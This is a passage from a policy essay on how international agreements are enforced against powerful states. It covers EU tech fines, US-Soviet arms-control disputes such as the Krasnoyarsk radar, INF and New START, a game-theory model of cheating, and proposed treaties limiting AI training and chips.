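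The Google advertising case is the best evidence that American pressure affected a decision. News reports at the time said the Commission had planned to announce the fine on 1 September 2025 but waited after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about tariff talks with Washington. The Commission announced the fine on 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. The pressure seems to have delayed the fine but not prevented it.

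The threats' effect on the size of the fines is less clear. Apple's fine was a tiny fraction of the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, and critics suspected that the Commission wanted to avoid provoking Trump. The Commission said it had considered the gravity and duration of the breach, and the law had applied for only about a year. Without records of the Commission's internal discussions, nobody can tell how much the threats reduced the amount.

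It is similarly hard to tell whether American threats caused the proposed delay to parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Washington disliked the law, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission might well have proposed the delay without any American threats. It did not postpone its own powers over general-purpose models, the powers that matter most to the leading American laboratories.

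### What an outside enforcer needs

Outside enforcement is most likely to work when the enforcers control something the target needs and can bear the retaliation. The EU controls access to a large market that AI companies need. It is less certain that the EU could bear retaliation, because European countries sell many goods to the United States and depend on it for cloud computing and defence. Under a 2023 regulation, the EU can answer economic coercion with its own restrictions on trade, investment and public contracts. A qualified majority of governments can approve these restrictions, so a single country that fears American tariffs could not block them.

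Protecting the ICC would be much harder. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. The EU tried this in 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, but large companies such as Total and Maersk stopped doing business with Iran anyway because they had much more to lose in the United States. A bank deciding whether to keep the ICC as a customer would face a similar choice. A public institution such as the European Central Bank would be safer, because it does not have to compete for American customers.

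The MSMT's eleven member governments can withstand whatever North Korea does to them, apart from the hacking it already carries out. But Russia and China are the main hosts of North Korean workers, and the members have not found a penalty that would make either country give up the labour. They could sanction Chinese companies more heavily, but China might retaliate against their trade.

Market power also has limits in AI. A company that earns money in Europe has a reason to answer the Commission's questions, even when the White House backs the company. But a government that wanted an advanced model for its own army would lose nothing if the EU banned the model's sale in Europe.

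## How nuclear rivals held each other to agreements without a judge

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could deter the other with fines or lost sales, and either could veto a penalty in the Security Council. Yet from 1972 they agreed to a series of limits on their nuclear arsenals. Each side enforced the limits by threatening to stop complying if the other cheated, a method that lawyers call reciprocity. Unlike the Baruch Plan, reciprocity needed no international authority or vote, so there was no decision for either side to veto. But a threat to abandon an agreement deters only a government that wants to keep it.

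### The parts of a bilateral agreement

In the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to build a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. A country with such a defence might have felt safe enough from retaliation to strike first. Under Article XII, each government checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means". Neither was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

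Later treaties added inspections, because a satellite can count missile silos but not the warheads on a missile. The two sides told each other the number, types and locations of their weapons, then checked these reports with satellites, visits and radar tracking of test flights. They accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Baker finds no known major failure in this system, which detected the few serious violations that anyone has discovered. A successful secret violation would not appear in that record, but the record is still much better than the IAEA's early one.

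The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet delegates discussed complaints. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). It was most useful where the treaty was vague. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000), most American complaints in the first fifteen years concerned grey areas, and the two governments settled many of them by agreeing on definitions, such as what counted as testing a missile "in ABM mode".

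If talks fail, the injured side decides how to respond. A White House paper of July 1988, attached to the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, explains what the United States thought it could lawfully do. It could answer any violation with steps the treaty already permitted, such as developing a weapon it did not ban. To suspend part of the treaty, it would first have to declare a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. It did not need a court's approval, although international law still required a proportionate response.

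Either side could also leave the ABM Treaty under Article XV, a withdrawal clause like the NPT's but with six months' notice instead of three. The United States gave notice in December 2001 because it wanted to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea, not because Russia had cheated. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range weapons that had never entered into force.

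### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles, and because such radars take years to build, the rule also gave each side advance notice that the other was preparing a nationwide defence. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

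The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the site mainly to save money. Drawing on a book by two Soviet experts, the American arms-control specialist Michael Krepon writes in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that the radar had to cover missile routes from the north-east, but permitted sites such as Norilsk had brutal weather and nothing to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site at Krasnoyarsk, and the government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

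The United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation in 1983. Soviet diplomats continued to say that the radar was for space tracking, but Katayev (1986), a Soviet arms-control official, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that it "indeed contradicts" Article VI. The Soviet government in turn accused the United States over a new radar it had put into service in Greenland and another it was building in Britain, both outside US territory. Washington said it was only modernising older radars. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials suggested in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* that both sides mothball the disputed radars.

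As a last resort, the six would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. That would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the Soviet Union made a similar offer publicly in July 1988.

Reagan's advisers disagreed over whether to declare a material breach. Twenty senators urged him to do so, but no government agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Opponents warned that the United States would look weak if it declared a breach and then did nothing. The administration chose to withhold new arms agreements, which the Soviet leadership wanted. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), issued that August, the United States declared that it could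 conclude no new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons or on defence and space while the radar stood. It also reserved the right to respond proportionately.

The Soviet position then weakened in stages. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a Soviet official privately conceded during the August talks that the radar was in the wrong place. In October 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to turn the site into an international space research centre, but the new administration of George H. W. Bush kept pressing, Asia Times reports. A year later Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. The radar had never operated, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that demolition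 was under way by late May 1990.

This is the best example of reciprocity correcting a great power's deliberate violation, but the correction took about seven years and depended on who was in charge in Moscow. Gorbachev wanted a treaty cutting long-range weapons, which he signed in 1991 as START I, and the radar was an obstacle to it. A Soviet leader less interested in such a treaty could have finished the radar. No judge could rule on the Soviet counter-charge. Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar gave his country the right to a clear answer about the American radars, but the United States kept both of them.

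### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Regular inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied mainly on its own intelligence.

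In July 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later said that the missile, the 9M729, could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. It also made three counter-charges. The most serious was that the United States could fire banned cruise missiles from the launchers at its missile-defence base in Romania. The others concerned armed drones and the target missiles used in US missile-defence tests. The United States rejected all three.

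The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. In 2017 the United States began research on a medium-range missile. The treaty allowed such research but prohibited testing or building the missile. This was the kind of proportionate response that the 1988 White House paper described, but it did not change Russian policy. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container, but the United States replied that a display could not prove the missile's range. The next month the United States gave notice of withdrawal and Russia suspended its participation. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

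Sixteen days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The test used the type of launcher Russia had complained about, though the Pentagon said the system in Romania was configured differently. This gave some support to Russia's main counter-charge, but the United States had not used the Romanian base in this way, and the charge would not have excused a banned Russian missile.

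The heaviest penalty available under the treaty was to end it, and Russia may have welcomed that. Krepon suggests, and admits he is speculating, that Russian generals wanted to recover missiles they believed Gorbachev should never have given up. If so, the end of the treaty let them deploy the missiles openly, and Moscow could share the blame because President Donald Trump decided to leave first. The United States also had a reason to want the treaty gone, because China had never joined it and had built large numbers of medium-range missiles.

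### New START from suspension to expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites during a confrontation with Washington and its NATO allies over Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

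Russia said it would still keep to the limits on warheads and missiles. The United States responded in kind, withholding its regular data on its forces from March 2023 and its notices of missile movements from June. It described both measures as reversible if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not, and both sides continued to go without the information. The numerical limits lasted longer, probably because either side could have added warheads if it saw the other doing so, but they were harder to check without inspections. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could not be certain.

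New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never accepted. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi agreed that new talks should begin as soon as possible. More than seven months later, the Kremlin complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October it called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous", according to a Vietnamese news report, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026).

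Russia and the United States blame each other for the lapse of New START. Russia's ambassador in Geneva says it lapsed because the United States wanted to keep extra nuclear capability available, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, which refuses to accept limits until the other two make substantial cuts. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to estimates reported in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. In a joint declaration in November 2026, the three countries' leaders criticised the ICC and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,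 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The limits ended because New START expired, not because of a violation. Reciprocity cannot make a government renew an agreement it no longer values. China's growing arsenal probably made the treaty less valuable to the United States, since it limited only American and Russian weapons.

### Whether compliance needs punishment

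Political scientists disagree about how much these threats matter. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes belong to what critics call the managerial school, which holds that states generally comply with their treaties for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They blame most breaches on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommend consultation, practical help and openness about what each state is doing. They argue that openness can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating.

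The managerial school objects to sanctions because only the major powers can impose them alone, they work best against weak countries, and retaliation over a minor violation can set off a long series of reprisals. The ABM commission's record supports this view, since better definitions settled many complaints. New START supports the warning about retaliation, because each side ended up with less information and neither got its inspections back.

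Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that states comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They compare such states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy music. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT I, a 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, mostly froze land-based launchers at existing numbers. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the two sides' total nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Compliance with such agreements reveals little about whether states would comply with a demanding one.

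Downs and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. The deeper the cut, the more each can gain by cheating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. A 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of only about 37%. The example is invented, but the reasoning also applies to arms. It is in tension with the rule of proportionate response, because deterring a violator means making it lose at least as much as it expects to gain by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to the other side.

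The naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in 1922 supports them. It was unusually ambitious, and several members deliberately broke it. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Technical help would not have changed this, because these governments already knew how to measure a ship's tonnage.

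The INF Treaty and START I are harder for Downs and colleagues' argument to explain, because both required deep cuts and neither had formal penalties. They admit that there is "no easy answer" here, but suggest that the treaties may have changed less than they appear to, because a collapsing Soviet Union might have cut its forces anyway. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement have.

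Krasnoyarsk fits the case for punishment better than the managerial account. Katayev's note shows that at least one Soviet official understood the rule, so ambiguity cannot explain why his government kept denying the violation. The Soviet Union could have paid the high cost of building at a permitted site or asked to change the treaty, so the violation was not really a problem of capacity. The prospect of losing START helped change the government's mind, and Downs and colleagues count linking treaties this way as enforcement. Still, the threat had been much less effective before Gorbachev decided he needed the new treaty.

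An agreement that stopped the United States and China from training their most capable AI systems would be very deep in this sense, because both are investing heavily in building such systems. Experience with treaties that required little change would be a poor guide to whether the two countries would comply.

### How strong the threat must be

A simple repeated game shows when the threat to stop complying is enough to deter cheating. In every period, two states each choose whether to comply or cheat. Each gains R per period while both comply and P while neither does. A state that cheats while the other complies gains T per period, with T larger than R and R larger than P. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures patience. If d is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90% of the same gain now. The other state discovers cheating after k periods and then never complies again, a response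 game theorists call the grim strategy.

1. Complying for ever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
2. Cheating brings T for k periods and P in every later period. Its total value is T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).
3. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP. Rearranging gives dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With illustrative values of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the other state detects cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, d⁴ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.84. Governments therefore have to be much more patient for the agreement to hold when detection is slower.

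The formula also helps explain the end of the INF Treaty. If a government would rather have no treaty than mutual compliance, P is larger than R. The right-hand side then exceeds 1, so no amount of patience makes the threat work. Russia's generals may have seen the treaty this way, and some American officials probably did too, because of China.

The model leaves out mistakes. A state that never forgave a violation would destroy a useful treaty over a false alarm, which is one reason real governments begin with consultation. The model also treats each state as a single actor, but Shevardnadze implied that the Soviet military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar.

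### When cheating could win outright

The calculation so far assumes that the injured state can still retaliate after it discovers the cheating. Now suppose that the cheat has a chance q of winning outright by then. Winning brings a prize worth W at that point, which replaces everything the cheat would have gained later. The value of cheating becomes:

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏ[qW + (1 − q)P/(1 − d)]

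With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, k = 4 and q = 0.2, lasting compliance is worth 3/0.1 = 30. Four periods of cheating are worth about 17.2. Gains after detection count for 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, of their value. The cheat has a 0.8 probability of not winning, in which case its later gains are worth 1/0.1 = 10. Cheating is therefore worth 17.2 + 0.656 × (0.2W + 8), or about 22.4 + 0.131W. That exceeds 30 once W is greater than about 58, a little less than twice the value of lasting compliance.

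The size of prize needed to make cheating pay depends on the chance of winning and on the speed of detection, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Chance of winning before detection | Cheating pays if W exceeds: detection after 4 periods | Cheating pays if W exceeds: detection after 1 period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 366 |
| 20% | 58 | 99 |
| 50% | 29 | 46 |

Faster detection would help even more than the table suggests, because it would usually lower the chance of winning as well.

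Cheating on the nuclear treaties offered little chance of outright victory. A few hundred extra warheads could not have disarmed a country that kept thousands, some of them on submarines at sea. Krepon points out that the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been an easy target in a war. The United States also had years to respond before the Soviet Union could finish it. The injured side could always match a violation later.

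A decisive lead in AI might remove that chance to catch up. If a state secretly trained a system that could disable its rival's weapons, or speed up AI research so much that the lead kept growing, the rival's threat to resume training would come too late. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, but the belief that it might be would be enough to weaken an agreement. Each government would have to consider whether the other was already cheating, and might cheat first to avoid losing. Baker warns that weak verification increases this temptation.

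The injured state would also need a response that still worked after it discovered the violation. It could keep enough chips and researchers ready to resume work quickly or, as some researchers propose, threaten to sabotage the rival's project. A reserve of chips and researchers would make secret cheating easier, so inspectors would have to watch it closely. The United States could safely spend seven years arguing about a radar. Under an AI agreement enforced by reciprocity, the injured state would have to discover a violation while it could still catch up, and it might have only months to do so.

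## What proposed AI agreements would do if the United States or China broke them

No international body has a mandate to punish a state for its work on AI. The Security Council could in principle declare an AI programme a threat to peace and impose sanctions, but the United States and China could each veto the resolution. There is also no treaty that limits AI training. The EU can fine companies that sell AI in Europe, but not a foreign government that trains a model for its own use.

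In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or give a government orders. A month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States voting against.

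The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. By early October they had not announced any limits on AI systems, inspections or penalties.

AI agreements with limits and penalties exist only as researchers' proposals. Most would work reasonably well against a weak country, but a violation by the United States or China would be a harder test.

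### A training run ten times over the limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting any training run to 10²⁴ floating-point operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025.

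Suppose an agreement with this limit is in force and a state-backed laboratory starts a run of 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s working at half speed would cross the limit on the third day and finish the run in about 23 days. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips would cost roughly $310 million, which many governments could afford.

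The violator would gain a substantial lead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, using ten times the computing is worth about two years of progress. A penalty might also come too late to undo the violation. The IAEA Board took almost fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance, and this training run takes less than a month. Inspectors can ship enriched uranium out of a country, but a trained model is a file, and nobody could be sure they had found every copy.

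In this test, the violator is first a weak state with no powerful friend, then a close ally of the United States or China, and finally the United States or China itself. The outcome depends on who would discover the training run, who would decide that it broke the agreement, who could block a penalty, and how much harm the penalty would do.

### An agency that reports to the Security Council

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested an "IAEA for AI". In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports the idea. He thinks such an agency would need access to the largest data centres, to check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had smuggled out a model. It would also need a neutral, international staff whose findings all sides trusted. He expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because the industry depends on one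 Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, ASML.

If a weak state carried out the forbidden training run, inspectors could report it, the agency's board could find a violation by majority vote, and the Security Council could impose sanctions. Iran's first case followed these steps in 2006. Sanctions would be a fairly good result even against a weak state, since only one of the IAEA's eight referrals led to new sanctions within a year.

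If a close ally of the United States or China broke an agreement, the board might still refer the case, but the ally's protector could veto sanctions. The United States or China could also veto sanctions on itself, and a recusal rule like the Charter's would not prevent this because it does not cover sanctions. A finding against either country would still embarrass it and could help other governments justify their own penalties. But inspectors would first need access to the site, and either country could have negotiated an exemption for its military laboratories.

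Brundage writes that an agency alone "would not tell us what to do" about a state that rejects the rules. He points out that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet countries still went to war. He also doubts that inspectors could see everything important. They could probably track the ten largest data centres, but not the thousand largest, and might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows.

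*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) similarly concludes from Iran, Syria and Russia that enforcement depends on what the great powers want. Wasil still sees value in inspections, partly because an AI agreement might not have to be permanent. Under one plan discussed in the paper, a joint international laboratory would study superintelligence in a secure facility while governments banned such work elsewhere. The ban would need to last only as long as the research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years.

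This is a good reason not to dismiss a regime just because strong states may eventually abandon it. But the joint laboratory would need the United States and China to obey the ban from the first day, and referral to the Security Council would not make either of them comply.

### The claim that referral is automatic

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, are more confident in the nuclear model. They want researchers and affected communities to have a formal power to stop military uses of AI, and they present the nuclear regime as proof that such powers work. One reason they give for its partial success is that "consequences were automatic". By their account, a violation led to a referral, and the Security Council imposed sanctions without further political negotiation. They also claim that no single state could shield a violator.

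The record contradicts both claims. The IAEA Board never referred South Korea or Egypt to the Security Council. The Council negotiated its sanctions one resolution at a time, and Russia alone ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Snapback came closest to an automatic penalty, but it applied only to Iran.

In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that states with nuclear weapons or vetoes "can shield themselves or allies", and conclude that AI governance should include mechanisms to prevent this. They are right about the problem, but the mechanisms they propose apply to universities, funding agencies, scientific conferences and the websites that host AI models. For example, a university could license software to a company on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance, and audit the company to check.

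These measures need no new treaty, but they would not work against the laboratory in the test case, because the government funding it would have to cut off its own project.

A small mathematical model in the paper has the same weakness, because it assumes that nobody can capture or override a binding veto, although a powerful government would have strong reasons to try. In the model, when n actors share responsibility for a decision, the enforceable share of that responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each additional actor coordinates with the rest. With the paper's values of α = 0.95 and n = 6, this share is about 0.13. The model sets it to 1 once a binding veto exists.

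### A council of two

The MIRI draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, instead of relying on the Security Council. A Technical Body does the daily work. Under the draft, every government must declare any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about forty years to complete the run in the test, so a cheater could not simply use a small undeclared cluster.

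The draft's main rules for a suspected violation are these:

- A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection by consensus, and the state must then open the site within 24 hours.
- If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
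- A single government can also take protective actions, including military force, on credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. Force is a last resort, and the Council reviews each action.

Enforcement against a weak state would be fast and severe. If Washington and Beijing agreed, inspectors could enter the suspected site the next day, and the state could lose its chips before the training run finished. But if the violator were an American ally, the United States could withhold its consent to an inspection or to a finding that the ally broke the agreement. China could do the same for one of its partners.

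The United States and China could also block action against themselves, because the Council can act only by consensus and the articles on its powers, inspections and disputes contain no recusal rule. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention and their Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but they leave out the voting rules that prevent a single state from blocking an inspection under the Convention or a decision by the Board.

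A veto by either power would protect a violator if the run were secret, but it would legally block a run that the laboratory declared. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and it cannot legally start if either refuses. Each power can also veto any attempt by the Technical Body to raise the limit.

Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because they think any agreement would be useless without them. They estimate that an American pause might delay the most advanced AI by only about six months, until a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They also expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests.

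Under the draft, the United States and China could also discover cheating without relying on the Council. Each would run its own verification programme, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. The parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China might therefore learn of a secret American training run even if the United States blocked an inspection, and the United States might learn of a Chinese one in the same way.

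China would then have to decide whether to act alone. Its legal case would be easy, because the draft treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, and China would not have to prove what the laboratory intended. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate response as aggression. The Council would review China's action by consensus, so China could block a finding that it had gone too far.

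The military risk would remain. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for protective actions. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in the United States or China would be far more dangerous because both have them, so the wronged government might prefer to leave the agreement and resume its own training.

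The withdrawal article is much stricter than the NPT's. A state must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under Council-approved control. Other governments could still take protective actions after it left. These terms would prevent at least a weak state from leaving the way North Korea left the NPT. But the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to data cited by Gomes. A president who wanted to leave to build superintelligence would not first dismantle the data centres needed to build it. The article also lets the country keep its Council vote during the notice period.

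The draft is most convincing if both governments believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. They would then expect to gain nothing by cheating, which removes the main danger found in the repeated-game calculation. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. A leader who only partly believed the warning might sign and keep a secret project as insurance. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects among the main threats to the agreement.

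### Certificates backed by trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade instead of force. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Each country's regulator would license and monitor its laboratories, and the organisation would check whether the regulator met international standards. A country could lose its certificate if its rules were too lax or it failed to enforce them, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, GovAI's shorter account of the plan.

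Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. After a transition period, a country might have to write these bans into law to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, in which each government hopes others will bear the economic losses. A government that refused to enforce the bans would risk losing its certificate, so governments could avoid punishing a violator only by acting together.

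The plan by Trager and colleagues draws on international bodies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They think strong states could accept it because their own regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, would deal with the companies and see their secrets. Weak states would gain access to a large market and could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

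In the test case, the organisation would ask whether the national regulator had allowed the run or failed to respond. A weak state that had sponsored the run could lose its certificate, its chip imports and many of its customers. Customs officers in each country would apply that country's own law, so no international court or Security Council vote would be needed. A close ally of a powerful state would face the same rules, but that state could lobby the board to accept a promise of reform.

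The Financial Action Task Force's treatment of Russia suggests how such a board might treat a strong state. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but by late 2025 it had not blacklisted Russia, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The blacklist then contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. It is debatable whether Russia met the technical criteria, but the listed countries were all much less important to the world economy.

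If the board did withdraw the United States' certificate, the bans would be extremely expensive for other countries to apply. American AI goes into software, financial services, medicines and machinery, and a country that stopped importing these products would hurt its own economy and probably face American tariffs. The organisation might withdraw the certificate of one government that refused to apply the bans, but if twenty large economies refused together, it would have to exclude them all or give in. Trager and colleagues are right that such a refusal would take collective action, but Washington would be well placed to organise it. China's size as a market and supplier would give it similar protection.

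The plan also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The rules would cover a state-funded company but not a defence ministry's laboratory. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because private companies do most advanced development and military arms control would take longer. They hope civilian rules could later serve as a model for military ones. The exclusion might make it easier for the United States and China to join, but it leaves the same loophole as the defence exemptions in European AI law.

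### Who can deny chips to whom

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. Its force would depend on who controlled the supply, because suppliers don't need an international body's permission to refuse to sell chips.

The United States is in the strongest position to cut off a violator's supply of advanced chips. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the machines that make them contain American technology. In 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It could cut off a weak state almost completely, and a Chinese ally nearly as easily. If the violator were an American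 ally, whether to cut it off would be mainly Washington's decision.

Existing chips are harder to control than new ones. According to Gomes, American prosecutors dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, which could complete the test run in about seven weeks.

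By Gomes's figures, China has about 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance, and it could do the training run with chips it already has. It also makes its own, less advanced chips. Export controls could slow a longer Chinese programme, but the United States doesn't use them only for safety and could sell exemptions. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

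Nobody has comparable control over American chips. In theory, Taiwan could stop supplying the United States with chips, and the Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines. Neither government is likely to try. Taiwan relies on American weapons and might need American help against a Chinese attack, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use light sources made in California.

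China has a different source of leverage in its exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on these exports. At the end of that month the two countries agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China could make the same threat if the United States broke an AI agreement. But this would be a form of reciprocity, and the United States could respond with new restrictions.

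*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building limits into the chips themselves. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine technical locks with export controls, production limits and a global register of chips. The paper compares some of these measures to employers withholding income tax from wages, since a lock would prevent a violation instead of punishing it later. One option is offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner keeps receiving new permission to use it.

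If each government licensed its own chips, the United States and China could approve their own violations. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt in their draft, an arrangement in which new chips would need approval from several parties to keep running. Much as with snapback, a violator could no longer protect itself by refusing to cooperate, because the chips would stop if the United States and China disagreed about a suspicious run.

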